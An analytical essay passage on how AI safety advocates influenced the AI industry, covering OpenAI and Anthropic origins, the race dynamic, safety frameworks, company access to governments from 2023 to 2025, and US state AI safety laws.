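Musk gave a simpler account in April 2026, when he testified that OpenAI exists because of a remark by Larry Page, a co-founder of Google. In his testimony, as quoted in Aaj TV's *Key takeaways from Musk's testimony at OpenAI trial*, Musk said he once asked Page what would happen if AI wiped out all humans. He said Page replied that this would be fine as long as the AI survived, and called him a "speciesist" for caring more about people. Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* (2026) calls the story "oft-told". It also reports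 that Musk told the court the only way to keep AI from killing everyone was to keep it away from people trying to profit from it, and later acknowledged that his own AI company, xAI, is for-profit.

Altman emphasized a different concern, testifying that he and his co-founders did not want any one person to control AGI (Gold and Delouya, 2026, *There was a ‘morale boost’ when Elon Musk left OpenAI*). He said he nearly did not start the company because Google seemed so far ahead.

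Each story helped the man who told it, since Musk was accusing the others of betraying a charity devoted to safety and Altman was accusing Musk of wanting control. The emails support Altman's claim that Musk wanted control and Musk's claim that he feared Google, though the two men's 2015 emails do not mention the quarrel with Page. Los Angeles Times' *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit, sides with OpenAI in bitter feud* (2026) reports that the jury found only that Musk had sued too late, so the verdict does not help to choose between the two stories. Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI avoided a costly court loss to Elon Musk* (2026) reports that the judge had also made clear early on that she did not want a debate about the dangers of AI.

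### Anthropic's founders and funders

Less of Anthropic's record is public. Landau-Taylor writes that Dario Amodei and his sister Daniela cited ideas about alignment, the problem of making AI pursue the goals people intend, when they left OpenAI to found the company. The investors are better evidence of the warnings' influence than this stated reason. Tallinn personally invested $25 million in the funding round he led. Dustin Moskovitz, a Facebook co-founder who has given heavily to AI safety work, also invested early. FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange run by Sam Bankman-Fried, soon added $500 million. Bankman-Fried was then the second-largest donor to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with its money and took up AI risk early.

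People who feared AI provided much of Anthropic's early funding, before Amazon invested $4 billion. Their money may have done little to increase the number of people building advanced AI, since the founders were already doing that at OpenAI and might well have stayed. But it did add another company, and in the race model an additional company makes all of them less careful.

Staff from the movement have continued to join Anthropic. Joe Carlsmith, who joined Open Philanthropy in 2019, left for Anthropic to help design the character of its Claude models.

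### Did safety advocates start the race?

Torres and Landau-Taylor largely agree on the history, though they disagree about AI. Torres attributes the advocates' behaviour to their belief that somebody will eventually build AGI, so it had better be them. In Torres's view, they then used the danger they had created to demand more power.

Landau-Taylor adds that the advocates supplied AI labs with workers as well as money. From 2015, leaders of the labs spoke and recruited at effective altruism conferences with the organisers' full support. Open Philanthropy directed $30 million to OpenAI in 2017, and its head, Holden Karnofsky, joined OpenAI's board. Landau-Taylor recalls asking two leaders of the movement in 2013 whether raising awareness might speed AI up. He says both admitted that it might and neither argued that the benefits would be greater. This is his own recollection, 12 years later,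 of a conversation in which he turned out to be right. He concedes that he and others were wrong to imagine a contest with foreign governments, when the actual race was between American companies seeking profit.

Some people who fear AI accept most of this history and still defend the companies. They argue that if the most careful developers had stayed out, less careful ones would have led, and that a campaign against AI companies would mainly hurt the more conscientious ones. This argument is less convincing because it has led people to found more than one company. OpenAI's founders did not trust DeepMind, and Anthropic's founders left OpenAI, so each new group that wanted to be the careful one added to the competition.

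The more common reply is that Google and Facebook would have raced anyway. Brockman's emails from February 2016 support this. He wrote that Facebook's AI lab had offered one researcher about $1.25 million a year and that Facebook was paying another $800,000. OpenAI was two months old and could not have caused those salaries by itself. Google Brain's 100,000 chips are further evidence. So is the transformer, the design behind today's language models, which Google researchers published in June 2017. Google's interest in AGI was not wholly independent of the advocates, since it had bought DeepMind in 2014, but Google Brain was already three years old by then.

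The sums also suggest that advocates affected the timing more than the outcome. *Elon Musk tells his side of OpenAI's beginnings* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that Musk gave OpenAI about $38 million. Together with Open Philanthropy's $30 million, that is about 0.5% of the $13 billion that Microsoft had invested by 2024. Microsoft had a commercial reason to invest, whether or not it feared extinction. But OpenAI had to exist before Microsoft could invest in it, and early money is often the hardest to find. The emails do not show whether Altman could have found another donor. In October 2015 he was still hoping for a commitment from Bill Gates.

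### Training from human feedback

Critics also charge that safety research made AI worth selling. A language model that has only learned to predict text will often continue a question with more questions instead of answering it. Training from human feedback changes this in three steps. People pick the better answer from pairs written by the model. A second model learns from these choices to predict which answers people will prefer. Developers then train the first model to give answers that the second one scores highly.

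Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind, including Paul Christiano, Amodei and Legg, published an influential version of reinforcement learning from human feedback in 2017. They used about 900 human comparisons to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip, which is easy to recognise but hard to define in code. They were interested in safety, because people also find it hard to write down exactly what they want from a powerful AI. henryaj argues that the technique proved essential to building the powerful AI its inventors feared.

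OpenAI's results support the charge. Its researchers reported in 2022 that people preferred the answers of a model trained on human ratings to those of GPT-3, which was more than 100 times larger. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November. But others had trained programs on human ratings before Christiano and Amodei, so henryaj goes too far in saying that the two invented the method. Google had also found in 2021 that it could make a language model follow instructions by training it on many written examples of tasks, without human ratings of its answers. Chatbots would probably have become usable that way, though perhaps later and with less polite answers.

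henryaj makes a similar charge about scaling laws, formulas that predict how much a model will improve with more data and computing power. They made it less risky to spend hundreds of millions of dollars on training. He cites the journalist Karen Hao, who describes Amodei pressing to use all 10,000 chips of a new Microsoft supercomputer for one model while many colleagues doubted it would work. Here too the knowledge was available elsewhere. Researchers at Baidu, the Chinese search company, had published similar regularities in 2017, three years before OpenAI's best-known paper on them. Baidu did not act on them by building GPT-3, however. Somebody had to make the bet as well as discover the formula, and at OpenAI one of those pushing hardest was a man who feared AI.

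None of these critics estimates how many years the advocates brought AI forward. Estimates will differ partly because people date the start of the race differently. Google had the transformer in 2017 and a capable chatbot, LaMDA, in 2021, so the advocates may have changed little if the race began with these discoveries. But Google kept LaMDA from the public until it had to hurry to respond to ChatGPT, and anyone who dates the race from the first popular product will give OpenAI much more of the blame. Estimates also depend on why chips improved. If chips would have improved at the same rate anyway, a later start would have been followed by faster progress, and the advocates' net effect shrinks with time. But if the rush to build chatbots paid for the better chips, the early start sped up everything after it.

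### Safety frameworks and their revision

Defenders also credit worried founders with changing how the industry behaves. Their best example is the published safety framework, which ties precautions to a model's dangerous abilities. Anthropic published the first, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. OpenAI followed that December and Google DeepMind in May 2024.

Anthropic, whose policy was the first framework, thanked the advocates at ARC Evals in writing and said that their proposal had inspired it. ARC Evals, a non-profit testing group now called METR, grew out of Christiano's research centre. It had also tested GPT-4 for OpenAI before the model's release, an early case of outside testing for dangerous abilities. Governments probably had more influence on the companies that adopted frameworks later. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish frameworks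 before the next summit, in France, and Meta released its first one just before that meeting. California has since passed a law requiring large developers to publish frameworks.

The companies later loosened some of these promises, citing competition as a reason. In April 2025 OpenAI reserved the right to relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its pledge to stop training whenever its safeguards fell behind. Its chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, told *Time* magazine that stopping alone would help nobody while competitors continued. These explanations deserve some suspicion, because a company looks better blaming a competitor than admitting that a promise has become a burden. Still, they fit what the race model predicts for a leader with a rival close behind. Advocates seem to have had enough influence to get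 promises written down, but not to make a company keep them if it would lose its lead by doing so.

A rule inside a company is even harder for outsiders to check. OpenAI eventually had an internal board that reviewed new models before release, much as Altman had proposed in 2015. *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI’s Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports testimony about this board from Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer. Murati said that Altman once told her the company's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip the board's review, and that she did not believe he was telling the truth. She now runs a competing company, but she was testifying under oath about a conversation she took part in. If her account is right, Altman was willing to bypass the board.

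### Resignations, letters and dismissals

Employees can see how AI companies handle safety, and some have objected publicly. In May 2024 Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's team on controlling superhuman AI, resigned and complained that safety had come second to new products. OpenAI dissolved the team less than a year after announcing it. The same month, reporters revealed that departing staff risked losing their shares if they criticised the company, and OpenAI released them from those terms. In June, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed a letter asking for the right to warn the public about risks. Employees and the press won former staff the freedom to criticise OpenAI, but there is little sign that they changed which models the company built or when it released them.

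The most effective employee letter so far had the opposite aim. OpenAI's directors removed Altman in November 2023, saying he had not been consistently candid with them. More than 700 of about 770 employees then signed a letter threatening to leave unless he came back, and he returned within days. Many employees may have trusted him more than the board, but they were also about to sell shares whose value depended on the company surviving. Employees have great power over an AI company when nearly all of them agree.

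More AI company staff now share the advocates' worries, judging by the many who signed *Pacing the Frontier* and by Coxon's resignation. On 9 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The company called their conduct a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that they broke its rules on sensitive information, the Associated Press reported that month. OpenAI denied that the dismissals were related to safety concerns or to speaking out.

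The three researchers reject this account and say OpenAI put its own interests before safety. Korbak says the company objected to how he communicated with METR, and that talking to METR was part of his job. In a joint letter, the three also said they feared the way OpenAI had talked about the dismissals was discouraging colleagues from disagreeing openly about safety.

Both accounts could be partly true, because a researcher can break a confidentiality rule by telling an outside tester something the tester needs to know. The messages to METR and the wording of the rule would show whether that happened and whether OpenAI had enforced the rule as strictly against people who leaked for other reasons. Even if OpenAI applied the rule fairly, employees who have watched three colleagues lose their jobs will probably tell outside testers less about a model, and the testers depend on that information.

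## Company access to governments, 2023 to 2025

In the spring of 2023 the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic began to meet senators and heads of government. By then the best-known warnings had started to appear, and ChatGPT had been released, with more than 100 million people using it by January, according to Murray (2023). Either the warnings or ChatGPT could explain why officials wanted to see the company heads. The records of these meetings help to separate the two explanations, because officials often gave their reasons for inviting someone and several of the companies they dealt with had never warned of extinction.

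### Four meetings and a statement

The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (22 March 2023) asked AI labs to pause for six months and governments to impose a moratorium if the labs refused. It also called for a dedicated regulator, tracking of large pools of computing power, liability for harm and public money for safety research. It said such decisions must not be left to "unelected tech leaders". No lab paused and no government imposed a moratorium. Six weeks after the letter, four tech leaders were at the White House.

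On 4 May 2023, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Sundar Pichai of Google met Vice President Kamala Harris and senior officials for two hours. President Biden joined them for part of the meeting, and The Express Tribune reported that he had experimented with ChatGPT. In its account of the meeting, the White House (2023) listed risks to safety, security, civil rights, privacy, jobs and democracy, but did not mention extinction or the pause letter. The only promise it recorded from the four men was to keep talking to the administration.

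Meta was not invited. An official said the meeting was for companies "currently leading in the space", especially in consumer products (Mollman, 2023, *The White House on why Mark Zuckerberg wasn't invited*). This commercial reason fits OpenAI, Microsoft and Google well, but it fits Anthropic badly. Anthropic did not open its own chatbot website to the public until July, and Meta was a much bigger company that had been doing AI research for a decade. Officials may have invited Anthropic because it had one of the few models that could compete with GPT-4, or because its founders were known for worrying about safety.

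Altman testified to a Senate Judiciary subcommittee on 16 May 2023. The transcript, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I* (2024), contains the most direct evidence for the claim that warnings bring access. The chairman, Richard Blumenthal, told Altman that the senators wanted him there because he had been "very constructive in calling attention to the pitfalls as well as the promise". But Blumenthal's reason for holding the hearing was that Congress had failed to regulate social media in time. Josh Hawley, the senior Republican, said the hearing could not have happened a year earlier because the technology "had not burst into public consciousness".

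It is also doubtful that Blumenthal had extinction in mind. He quoted Altman's earlier statement that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence, then suggested that Altman might have been thinking of jobs. Altman answered the question about jobs. Another witness, the scientist Gary Marcus, pointed out that employment was not Altman's worst fear and that Altman had never told the senators what was. Altman then said he feared that the industry would cause "significant harm to the world", still without mentioning extinction. His earlier warnings may have helped get him invited, but he made little use of them at the hearing.

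Sam Altman proposed that the government might license and test models above some threshold of ability, and PBS's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman testifies before Senate Judiciary Committee* (2023) reports that he wanted an American or global agency to do it. Senator Richard Durbin, referring to IBM as well as OpenAI, could not recall large companies ever coming to "plead with us to regulate them". Christina Montgomery of IBM, who testified alongside Altman, wanted rules for particular uses of AI but not for the technology itself, and said her company had held this view for years. The senators were evidently pleased to hear businesses ask for rules of any kind, and IBM was received just as well without predicting a catastrophe.

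Altman gained a good deal from the visit. Fortune (2023) reported that he had dined with dozens of members of Congress the night before, and that several said they were impressed. Quartz's *The executive behind ChatGPT called for Congress to regulate AI* contrasted his hearing with the hostile ones that technology companies usually face. According to the law firm Pillsbury, Durbin and three other senators from both parties supported a federal AI agency, but Congress has not created one. Altman's proposal would have bound OpenAI and, as Andreessen feared, might have burdened smaller rivals more. Since nobody enacted it, it had neither effect.

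On 24 May 2023 Prime Minister Rishi Sunak met Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind in London. The UK Government's *PM meeting with leading CEOs in AI* (2023) records that they discussed risks "ranging from disinformation and national security, to existential threats". The three agreed to work closely with a new government taskforce on advanced models, which had £100 million in initial funding, and in June Sunak announced that their companies would give it early or priority access to their models for safety research. Sunak also met Pichai, whose company owns DeepMind, on 26 May. The UK Government's *PM meeting with Sundar Pichai* (2023) records that they discussed economic growth and Britain's ambition to be a technology superpower.

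All three of his guests on 24 May signed the extinction statement, which was published six days later. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) notes that executives from Microsoft and Google also signed, but that nobody leading Meta did. The statement came out after all these meetings, so it cannot have caused them, but earlier warnings by the same people could have.

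The statement reached heads of government. Sunak shared it online and wrote that his government was "looking very carefully at this". In September Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, quoted the whole sentence in her annual speech to the European Parliament, which Price cites as a sign of how far the subject had spread. In Washington the Center for AI Safety saw a rapid change of attitude. Biden's press secretary had laughed at a question about extinction a couple of months earlier, and now the administration's research plan called for work on the "existential risk" of AGI. But the administration had published that plan on 23 May, a week before the statement, so it may instead reflect the pause letter or years of work by researchers whom officials already knew.

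### Promises to the White House

On 21 July 2023, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made voluntary commitments to the White House. The main commitments in the White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) were to test models before release, partly with independent experts; share information about risks; protect models from theft; and develop ways to mark AI-generated content. The promises about particular models covered only future models more powerful than any then available, so they did not require tests of GPT-4 or other models already on the market.

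The commitments were not enforceable, as VentureBeat noted. A year later, Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House* found that the companies were keeping them inconsistently. In return for the commitments, the companies got a public event with the president and a say in what counted as good behaviour. Brandie Nonnecke, a policy researcher at Berkeley, told Tech Brew in *The problem with Big Tech's voluntary AI safety commitments* (2023) that the companies wanted to help write the test they would be graded on.

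After the meeting in May, the White House held another that summer on cybersecurity threats, at the AI companies' request. GovAI's *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context* reports that the government had also briefed leading labs on how to protect themselves. An AI company would find such briefings useful whether or not it feared that AI could cause human extinction, and a government worried about Chinese spies would have its own reasons to give them.

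Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, thought the warnings had influenced the text. She pointed to the request that companies pay attention to whether models could copy themselves, which she attributed to a fantasy about machines taking over. The request is reasonable evidence that the AI safety movement helped set the agenda, since hardly anyone outside it was worrying about self-replicating models in 2022. Bender suggested that Nvidia and IBM were missing from the list because they did not play "that game so much", meaning talk of AGI and the need to protect humanity from it.

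Her second suggestion proved wrong within two months. On 12 September the White House (2023) announced that Nvidia and IBM had joined, along with Adobe, Cohere, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability. Apple followed in July 2024. Companies that had no interest in talk of extinction could join if they sold enough AI, or the chips to run it.

Morrison Foerster's *AI Leaders Commit to White House Supported Guidelines* said the promises might guide future regulation or forestall it by making Congress feel less urgency. The administration called them a bridge to government action. Both were partly right, since Congress passed no general AI law but Biden signed an executive order within four months.

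### An order, a summit and two institutes

Biden's order of 30 October 2023 created the first binding duty for American AI companies. Anyone training a model with more than 10²⁶ arithmetical operations, more than any company was known to have used by then, had to tell the government and share the results of its safety tests. This resembles two of the pause letter's requests, which were to track computing power and to allow outside scrutiny. The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions and Receives Additional Major Voluntary Commitment* (2024) describes the order as building on the companies' commitments, which suggests that the meetings influenced the text more directly than the letter did.

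Officials gave mixed reasons for the order. Bruce Reed, Biden's deputy chief of staff, told the Associated Press that the president had seen fake images of himself and his dog and had heard cloned voices. Reed said Biden had also watched a *Mission: Impossible* film about a rogue AI, which added to his worries. Fear of losing control of AI may explain the order's reporting rule, but it doesn't explain most of the order, much of which dealt with discrimination, privacy, workers and government use of AI.

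Two days later Sunak opened the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, where the United States, China, 26 other countries and the European Union signed a declaration that used the AI safety movement's terms. *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* (Wasil and Durgin, 2024) quotes its warning of "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". The paper collects only statements that acknowledged extreme risks, so it cannot show how common such views were among officials. Some of the officials it quotes cited the warnings as their reason for concern. Representative Don Beyer, for example, said that as long as thoughtful people like Hinton feared the end of humanity, he could not ignore it.

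Companies attended the summit alongside ministers. Several, including Meta and Amazon, agreed that governments should help test new models before release, although the agreement was not legally binding. Britain and the United States announced AI safety institutes to do the testing. In August 2024 the American institute signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave it access to major new models before and after release.

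The AI Now Institute, a research group that criticises the power of technology companies, argues that official concern about existential risk ended up strengthening the industry's ties to government. It points out that nearly all the work was voluntary and that the institutes developed their methods with companies such as Anthropic and Scale AI. This is the critics' strongest argument about access, because joint testing programmes put company engineers in regular contact with officials, and those programmes would not have existed without concern about dangerous models.

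But this kind of contact also has a drawback for the companies, because officials could examine a product before its launch and find faults in it, which most regulators of software cannot do. The tests were also voluntary because the American institute was part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which has no power to regulate AI companies and has always written standards with industry, on subjects including fire safety and encryption. Compulsory tests would have required a law from Congress, and the warnings had not persuaded it to pass one.

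The order also told the Department of Homeland Security to set up an advisory board on AI in critical infrastructure. When the department named the board's 22 members in April 2024, 13 were company executives, including the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Google, Nvidia, IBM, Delta Air Lines and an oil company. Members could advise the department but took on no other duties. The secretary, Alejandro Mayorkas, said he had deliberately left out social media companies, which excluded Meta for reasons unrelated to its views on extinction.

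### Who got in, and when

The lists of participants allow a rough comparison between companies whose chief executives warned of extinction and companies whose chief executives did not.

| Company | Chief executive signed extinction statement | White House, 4 May 2023 | Sunak, 24 May 2023 | Voluntary commitments | Homeland Security board |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | Yes | July 2023 | Yes |
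| Anthropic | Yes | Yes | Yes | July 2023 | Yes |
| Google | No, but DeepMind's head did | Yes | DeepMind only | July 2023 | Yes |
| Microsoft | No, but other executives did | Yes | No | July 2023 | Yes |
| Amazon | No | No | No | July 2023 | Yes |
| Meta | No | No | No | July 2023 | No |
| IBM | No | No | No | September 2023 | Yes |
| Nvidia | No | No | No | September 2023 | Yes |

In May 2023, only companies with a signatory among their executives got the meetings. Eleven weeks later Amazon and Meta were at the White House too, and by the following spring only Meta was missing from the board. If the warnings gave some companies an advantage, it was access a few months earlier. Even that is uncertain, because the companies that warned also had the best models, and eight companies are too few to separate the effects of the warnings from those of the models. Anthropic is the only one whose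 early access is hard to explain by size or sales.

Civil society groups had a different kind of access. Harris met consumer, labour and civil rights leaders in July 2023, a few days before the companies announced their commitments, but those leaders were not given anything to sign or refuse. Some campaigners attended the Bletchley summit, including the AI Now Institute's director, while more than 100 organisations signed an open letter complaining that the summit had marginalised the people AI affected most. Harris partly took their side, saying in a speech in London during the summit that existential threats demanded action but so did harms that "to many people, also feel existential". The Homeland Security board had several members from civil rights groups and think tanks, but none from an organisation devoted mainly to preventing extinction.

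A warning seems to have gained more access to officials for someone who also had a product. The Future of Life Institute issued the most famous warning of 2023, but its contribution to Altman's hearing was a memorandum in the written record. Officials wanted to meet people who could test a model or withhold it. An advocacy group can only ask others to do so, and the institute was asking for a pause that officials did not want.

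### The reversal of 2025

The change of tone began under Biden. In October 2024 his national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, gave a speech that, according to the AI Now Institute, defined the government's main job as helping frontier AI companies stay ahead of China. A presidential memorandum that month described a public computing programme for researchers as a matter of national competitiveness, whereas the programme's supporters had presented it as a counterweight to the big companies.

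Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, and three days later signed one called "Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence". In his Paris speech that February, Vice President Vance said that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the AI future. According to Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*, he also suggested that companies asking for regulation might be trying to crush their future competitors. Andreessen had made the same argument about such requests, which senators had welcomed in 2023.

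AI companies kept their access to governments in 2025 even as the American and British governments put less emphasis on safety, which suggests that the access did not depend on warnings about AI. On 21 January, the day after Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI, Altman stood beside him at the White House to announce Stargate, a plan to spend up to $500 billion on data centres. Nobody asked Altman for a safety commitment in return. In June the Commerce Department renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said innovators would "no longer be limited by these standards", but he kept the institute and described it as the industry's primary point of contact in the government. Britain had renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February and announced a partnership with Anthropic the same day.

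In May 2025, Altman returned to the Senate to testify before a different committee, at a hearing called "Winning the AI Race". In his written statement, *Testimony of Sam Altman* (2025), he said it was an honour to be back. He warned against rules that would slow American companies down, and when Senator Ted Cruz asked about requiring approval before a model's release, Altman called the idea disastrous. He had suggested licences himself two years earlier. Fortune (2025) described the senators as largely friendly and deferential. The two hearings are about as close to an experiment as this history offers. Altman reversed his request and received the same welcome, so the request for regulation cannot have earned it the second time.

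OpenAI was far larger in 2025 than in 2023, and senators already knew Altman. A warning could have won him his first invitation, and his company's size the second. The comparison therefore shows that he no longer needed to sound worried in 2025, but not whether he had needed to in 2023.

The companies' written requests changed too. In February 2025 the White House invited comments on a national AI Action Plan and received more than 10,000. OpenAI warned about China and asked for protection from state AI laws, the freedom to train on copyrighted work, and faster construction of power plants and data centres. Google wanted much the same, and worried that export controls would hurt American cloud companies. Anthropic, the company most associated with warnings about AI, now also argued largely in terms of national security and speed. It favoured stricter export controls and continued government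 testing for dangers such as biological weapons, and asked for 50 gigawatts of additional electricity supply by 2027.

The plan Trump published in July gave each of the companies something it had asked for. It promised faster permits for data centres, directed agencies to consider a state's AI rules when awarding money, and kept a role for the renamed institute in testing models for national security risks. This overlap is weak evidence that the companies influenced the plan. Trump had set the goal of American dominance in his January order, weeks before any company sent its comments, so the companies may have been telling officials what those officials already believed. The overlap is even weaker evidence about the effect of extinction warnings, which the companies had mostly stopped including in such documents.

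Anthropic's experience under Trump is the strongest evidence against the idea that warnings generally bring access. Amodei kept warning publicly after others had stopped. He was not among the technology leaders at Trump's White House dinner in September 2025, which Altman, Pichai, Nadella and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg attended. The following month David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of a "regulatory capture strategy based on fearmongering". Amodei had also supported Trump's opponent and opposed a proposal to block state AI laws, so his warnings were not the only possible cause of the dispute. The government still bought Anthropic's models, and officials returned to the idea of pre-release review in 2026 because of what one of those models could do.

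## Who supported and opposed AI safety laws

David Sacks's accusation that Anthropic was seeking regulatory capture can be partly tested against the history of AI safety bills. If safety laws mainly serve large AI companies, those companies should ask for them, and smaller rivals should bear most of the cost. California, New York and Illinois have enacted such laws since 2025, after a stronger California bill failed in 2024, and the companies took positions on these bills.

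### California's first bill

State Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. California lets outside groups officially sponsor bills, and this one's sponsors included the lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety, which had published the extinction statement the year before. The bill covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Myrow explained in *California could be the first state to require standards for powerful AI* that developers of these models would have to guard against disasters such as cyberattacks on infrastructure, and that the state's attorney general could sue them if their technology harmed people.

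OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill, the reverse of what the capture claim predicts. The AI Now Institute points out that Altman had told the Senate regulation was "essential" only fifteen months before OpenAI lobbied against the bill. OpenAI argued that the federal government should make such rules. That is consistent with what Altman had asked for in 2023, but it was also convenient while Congress was passing no such rules.

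Other opponents had less to lose from the bill. Andrew Ng, a Stanford professor and former Google executive, told Myrow that developers of a general-purpose technology could not know what the bill required of them. Eight Democratic members of Congress wrote to Governor Newsom that they feared for California's "innovation economy". Elon Musk, whose new company xAI was then trying to catch up, supported the bill.

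Anthropic's role comes closer to what critics describe. In July 2024 it wrote to legislators that it would support the bill only if they changed it. It objected to creating a state agency for frontier models and to letting the attorney general sue over poor precautions before any disaster had happened. In August Wiener dropped the agency and narrowed the power to sue. The next draft contained changes Anthropic had requested in writing, which is strong evidence that it influenced the bill. But the changes eased the requirements for every developer the bill covered, so they gave Anthropic no advantage over a start-up. Anthropic then told Newsom that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", though it was not certain. Newsom vetoed the bill in September.

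### Weaker laws and friendlier companies

After the veto, Newsom asked a group of academics for advice, and they recommended making companies disclose more. Wiener's next bill, SB 53, followed that approach. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, report serious incidents to the state within 15 days, and protect whistleblowers. It omits SB 1047's liability rules and its requirement that developers be able to shut a model down. Anthropic endorsed SB 53. OpenAI asked Newsom to let companies comply by following European or federal arrangements, and several trade associations opposed the bill. Newsom signed it in September 2025.

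New York's law was weakened more before the governor signed it. The Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, written by Assemblymember Alex Bores, passed the legislature in June 2025. It barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and set fines of up to $30 million for repeat violations. In December, Governor Kathy Hochul proposed replacing the text with the wording of California's SB 53, according to Transformer's *We're in the dumbest timeline*. The final law follows that law's model, but gives companies only 72 hours to report an incident. It dropped the ban on risky releases and cut the maximum fine to $3 million. OpenAI and Anthropic welcomed the result.

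The companies' support therefore grew as the laws became weaker. A simple explanation is that companies accept rules that place little burden on them, particularly rules that require something they already do. OpenAI and Anthropic, for example, had both been publishing safety frameworks since 2023. Andreessen's theory that big companies want heavy rules to keep others out does not explain why they preferred weaker laws.

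A critic could still call this capture in a broader sense if a weak law replaced a stronger one that would otherwise have passed. That is doubtful in California, where Newsom had already vetoed the stronger bill. It is more plausible in New York, where both houses had approved Bores's version and it needed only Hochul's signature. But she may also have been responding to the federal government. President Trump signed an order against state AI laws in the same week that Transformer reported her proposal.

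### Illinois and the audit requirement

In April 2026, OpenAI supported Illinois bill SB 3444, which would have limited developers' liability for catastrophes. Anthropic preferred another Illinois bill, SB 3261, which required developers to publish safety and child protection plans and made them liable for serious harm to children. Experts told Fortune (2026) that SB 3444 was very weak and unlikely to pass.

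A month later both companies testified for a third bill, SB 315, sponsored by Senator Mary Edly-Allen and Representative Daniel Didech. Only five senators voted against it, and the House passed it unanimously. Schweikert (2026), in *Bill regulating powerful AI models advances*, reports that legislators were trying to set a de facto national standard "at the urging of industry lobbyists". OpenAI called this strategy "reverse federalism", according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*.

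Four parties recommended or requested the amendments to SB 315: Anthropic, Senate Republicans, the state's emergency management agency, and Secure AI, a non-profit that campaigns for AI regulation. The amendments clarified who could carry out audits, postponed a deadline to 2028 and stated that the bill created no civil liability. Schweikert does not say who asked for which change. The liability clause would suit Anthropic, but Republicans might have wanted it just as much.

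Illinois's law, the third by a state, was stronger than the first two, which suggests that companies did not control the process. It requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year. According to MultiState, advocates had tried and failed to get audits into the earlier laws. TechNet, a trade association of technology executives, objected that the auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards, but OpenAI and Anthropic supported the bill.

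However, the audit is a modest burden. Scott Wisor of Secure AI, who helped shape the bill, said that an auditor only checks whether a company follows its own framework (Dougherty 2026, *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*). A company could follow a bad framework perfectly and still release a dangerous model.

### Who pays for the rules

All three state laws place their heaviest duties on developers that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations and had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. Developers that exceed the computing threshold but have less revenue have lighter duties. SB 1047 had no revenue test, so it could have covered a start-up with a lot of funding and no revenue.

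The revenue threshold matters because much of the cost of compliance is fixed. A company needs roughly the same lawyers, reports and auditors whether it has a thousand customers or a hundred million. Reliable figures for this cost are hard to come by, so suppose it is $5 million a year. As a share of revenue, companies of different sizes would pay:

| Annual revenue | No exemption | Exemption up to $500 million |
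|---|---|---|
| $10 million | 50% | 0% |
| $100 million | 5% | 0% |
| $600 million | 0.8% | 0.8% |
| $50 billion | 0.01% | 0.01% |

Without an exemption for start-ups, the rule could close the smallest company while hardly affecting the largest, as Andreessen feared. An exemption spares start-ups the cost and gives them a slight advantage over their competitors. A company just above the threshold still pays about 80 times as large a share of its revenue as the largest company does. But that share is less than 1%, which is unlikely to keep anyone out of a business where a single training run can cost $100 million. Yandle's test for bootleggers was whether a law set stricter standards for newcomers, and these laws set looser ones.

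Jeremy Kudon, who directs a coalition of AI start-ups called the American Innovators Network, told Illinois legislators that audits were an "expensive requirement" for companies with few or no lawyers, though most such companies earn far less than the $500 million threshold. He argues more convincingly that the definition of a frontier developer could eventually include small companies that adapt somebody else's large model, and that $500 million will soon not be much money for an AI company. Legislators could address the second problem by raising the threshold.

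Safety laws can also hurt start-ups indirectly. Many build products on models that bigger companies release for anyone to download. Many opponents of SB 1047 feared that it would make developers liable for what strangers did with their models, and a developer facing that liability might stop releasing them. This was a more serious objection to SB 1047 than to the later laws, which mostly require disclosure.

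Anthropic has proposed a different threshold for federal law. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), the company's framework applies to developers of very large models that have more than $500 million in yearly AI revenue or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research. The research spending condition would cover a rich laboratory with no sales, such as a new competitor. It would also cover a dangerous model that its developer had not yet sold, so it is consistent with either a safety motive or a competitive one.

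### Attempts to override state laws

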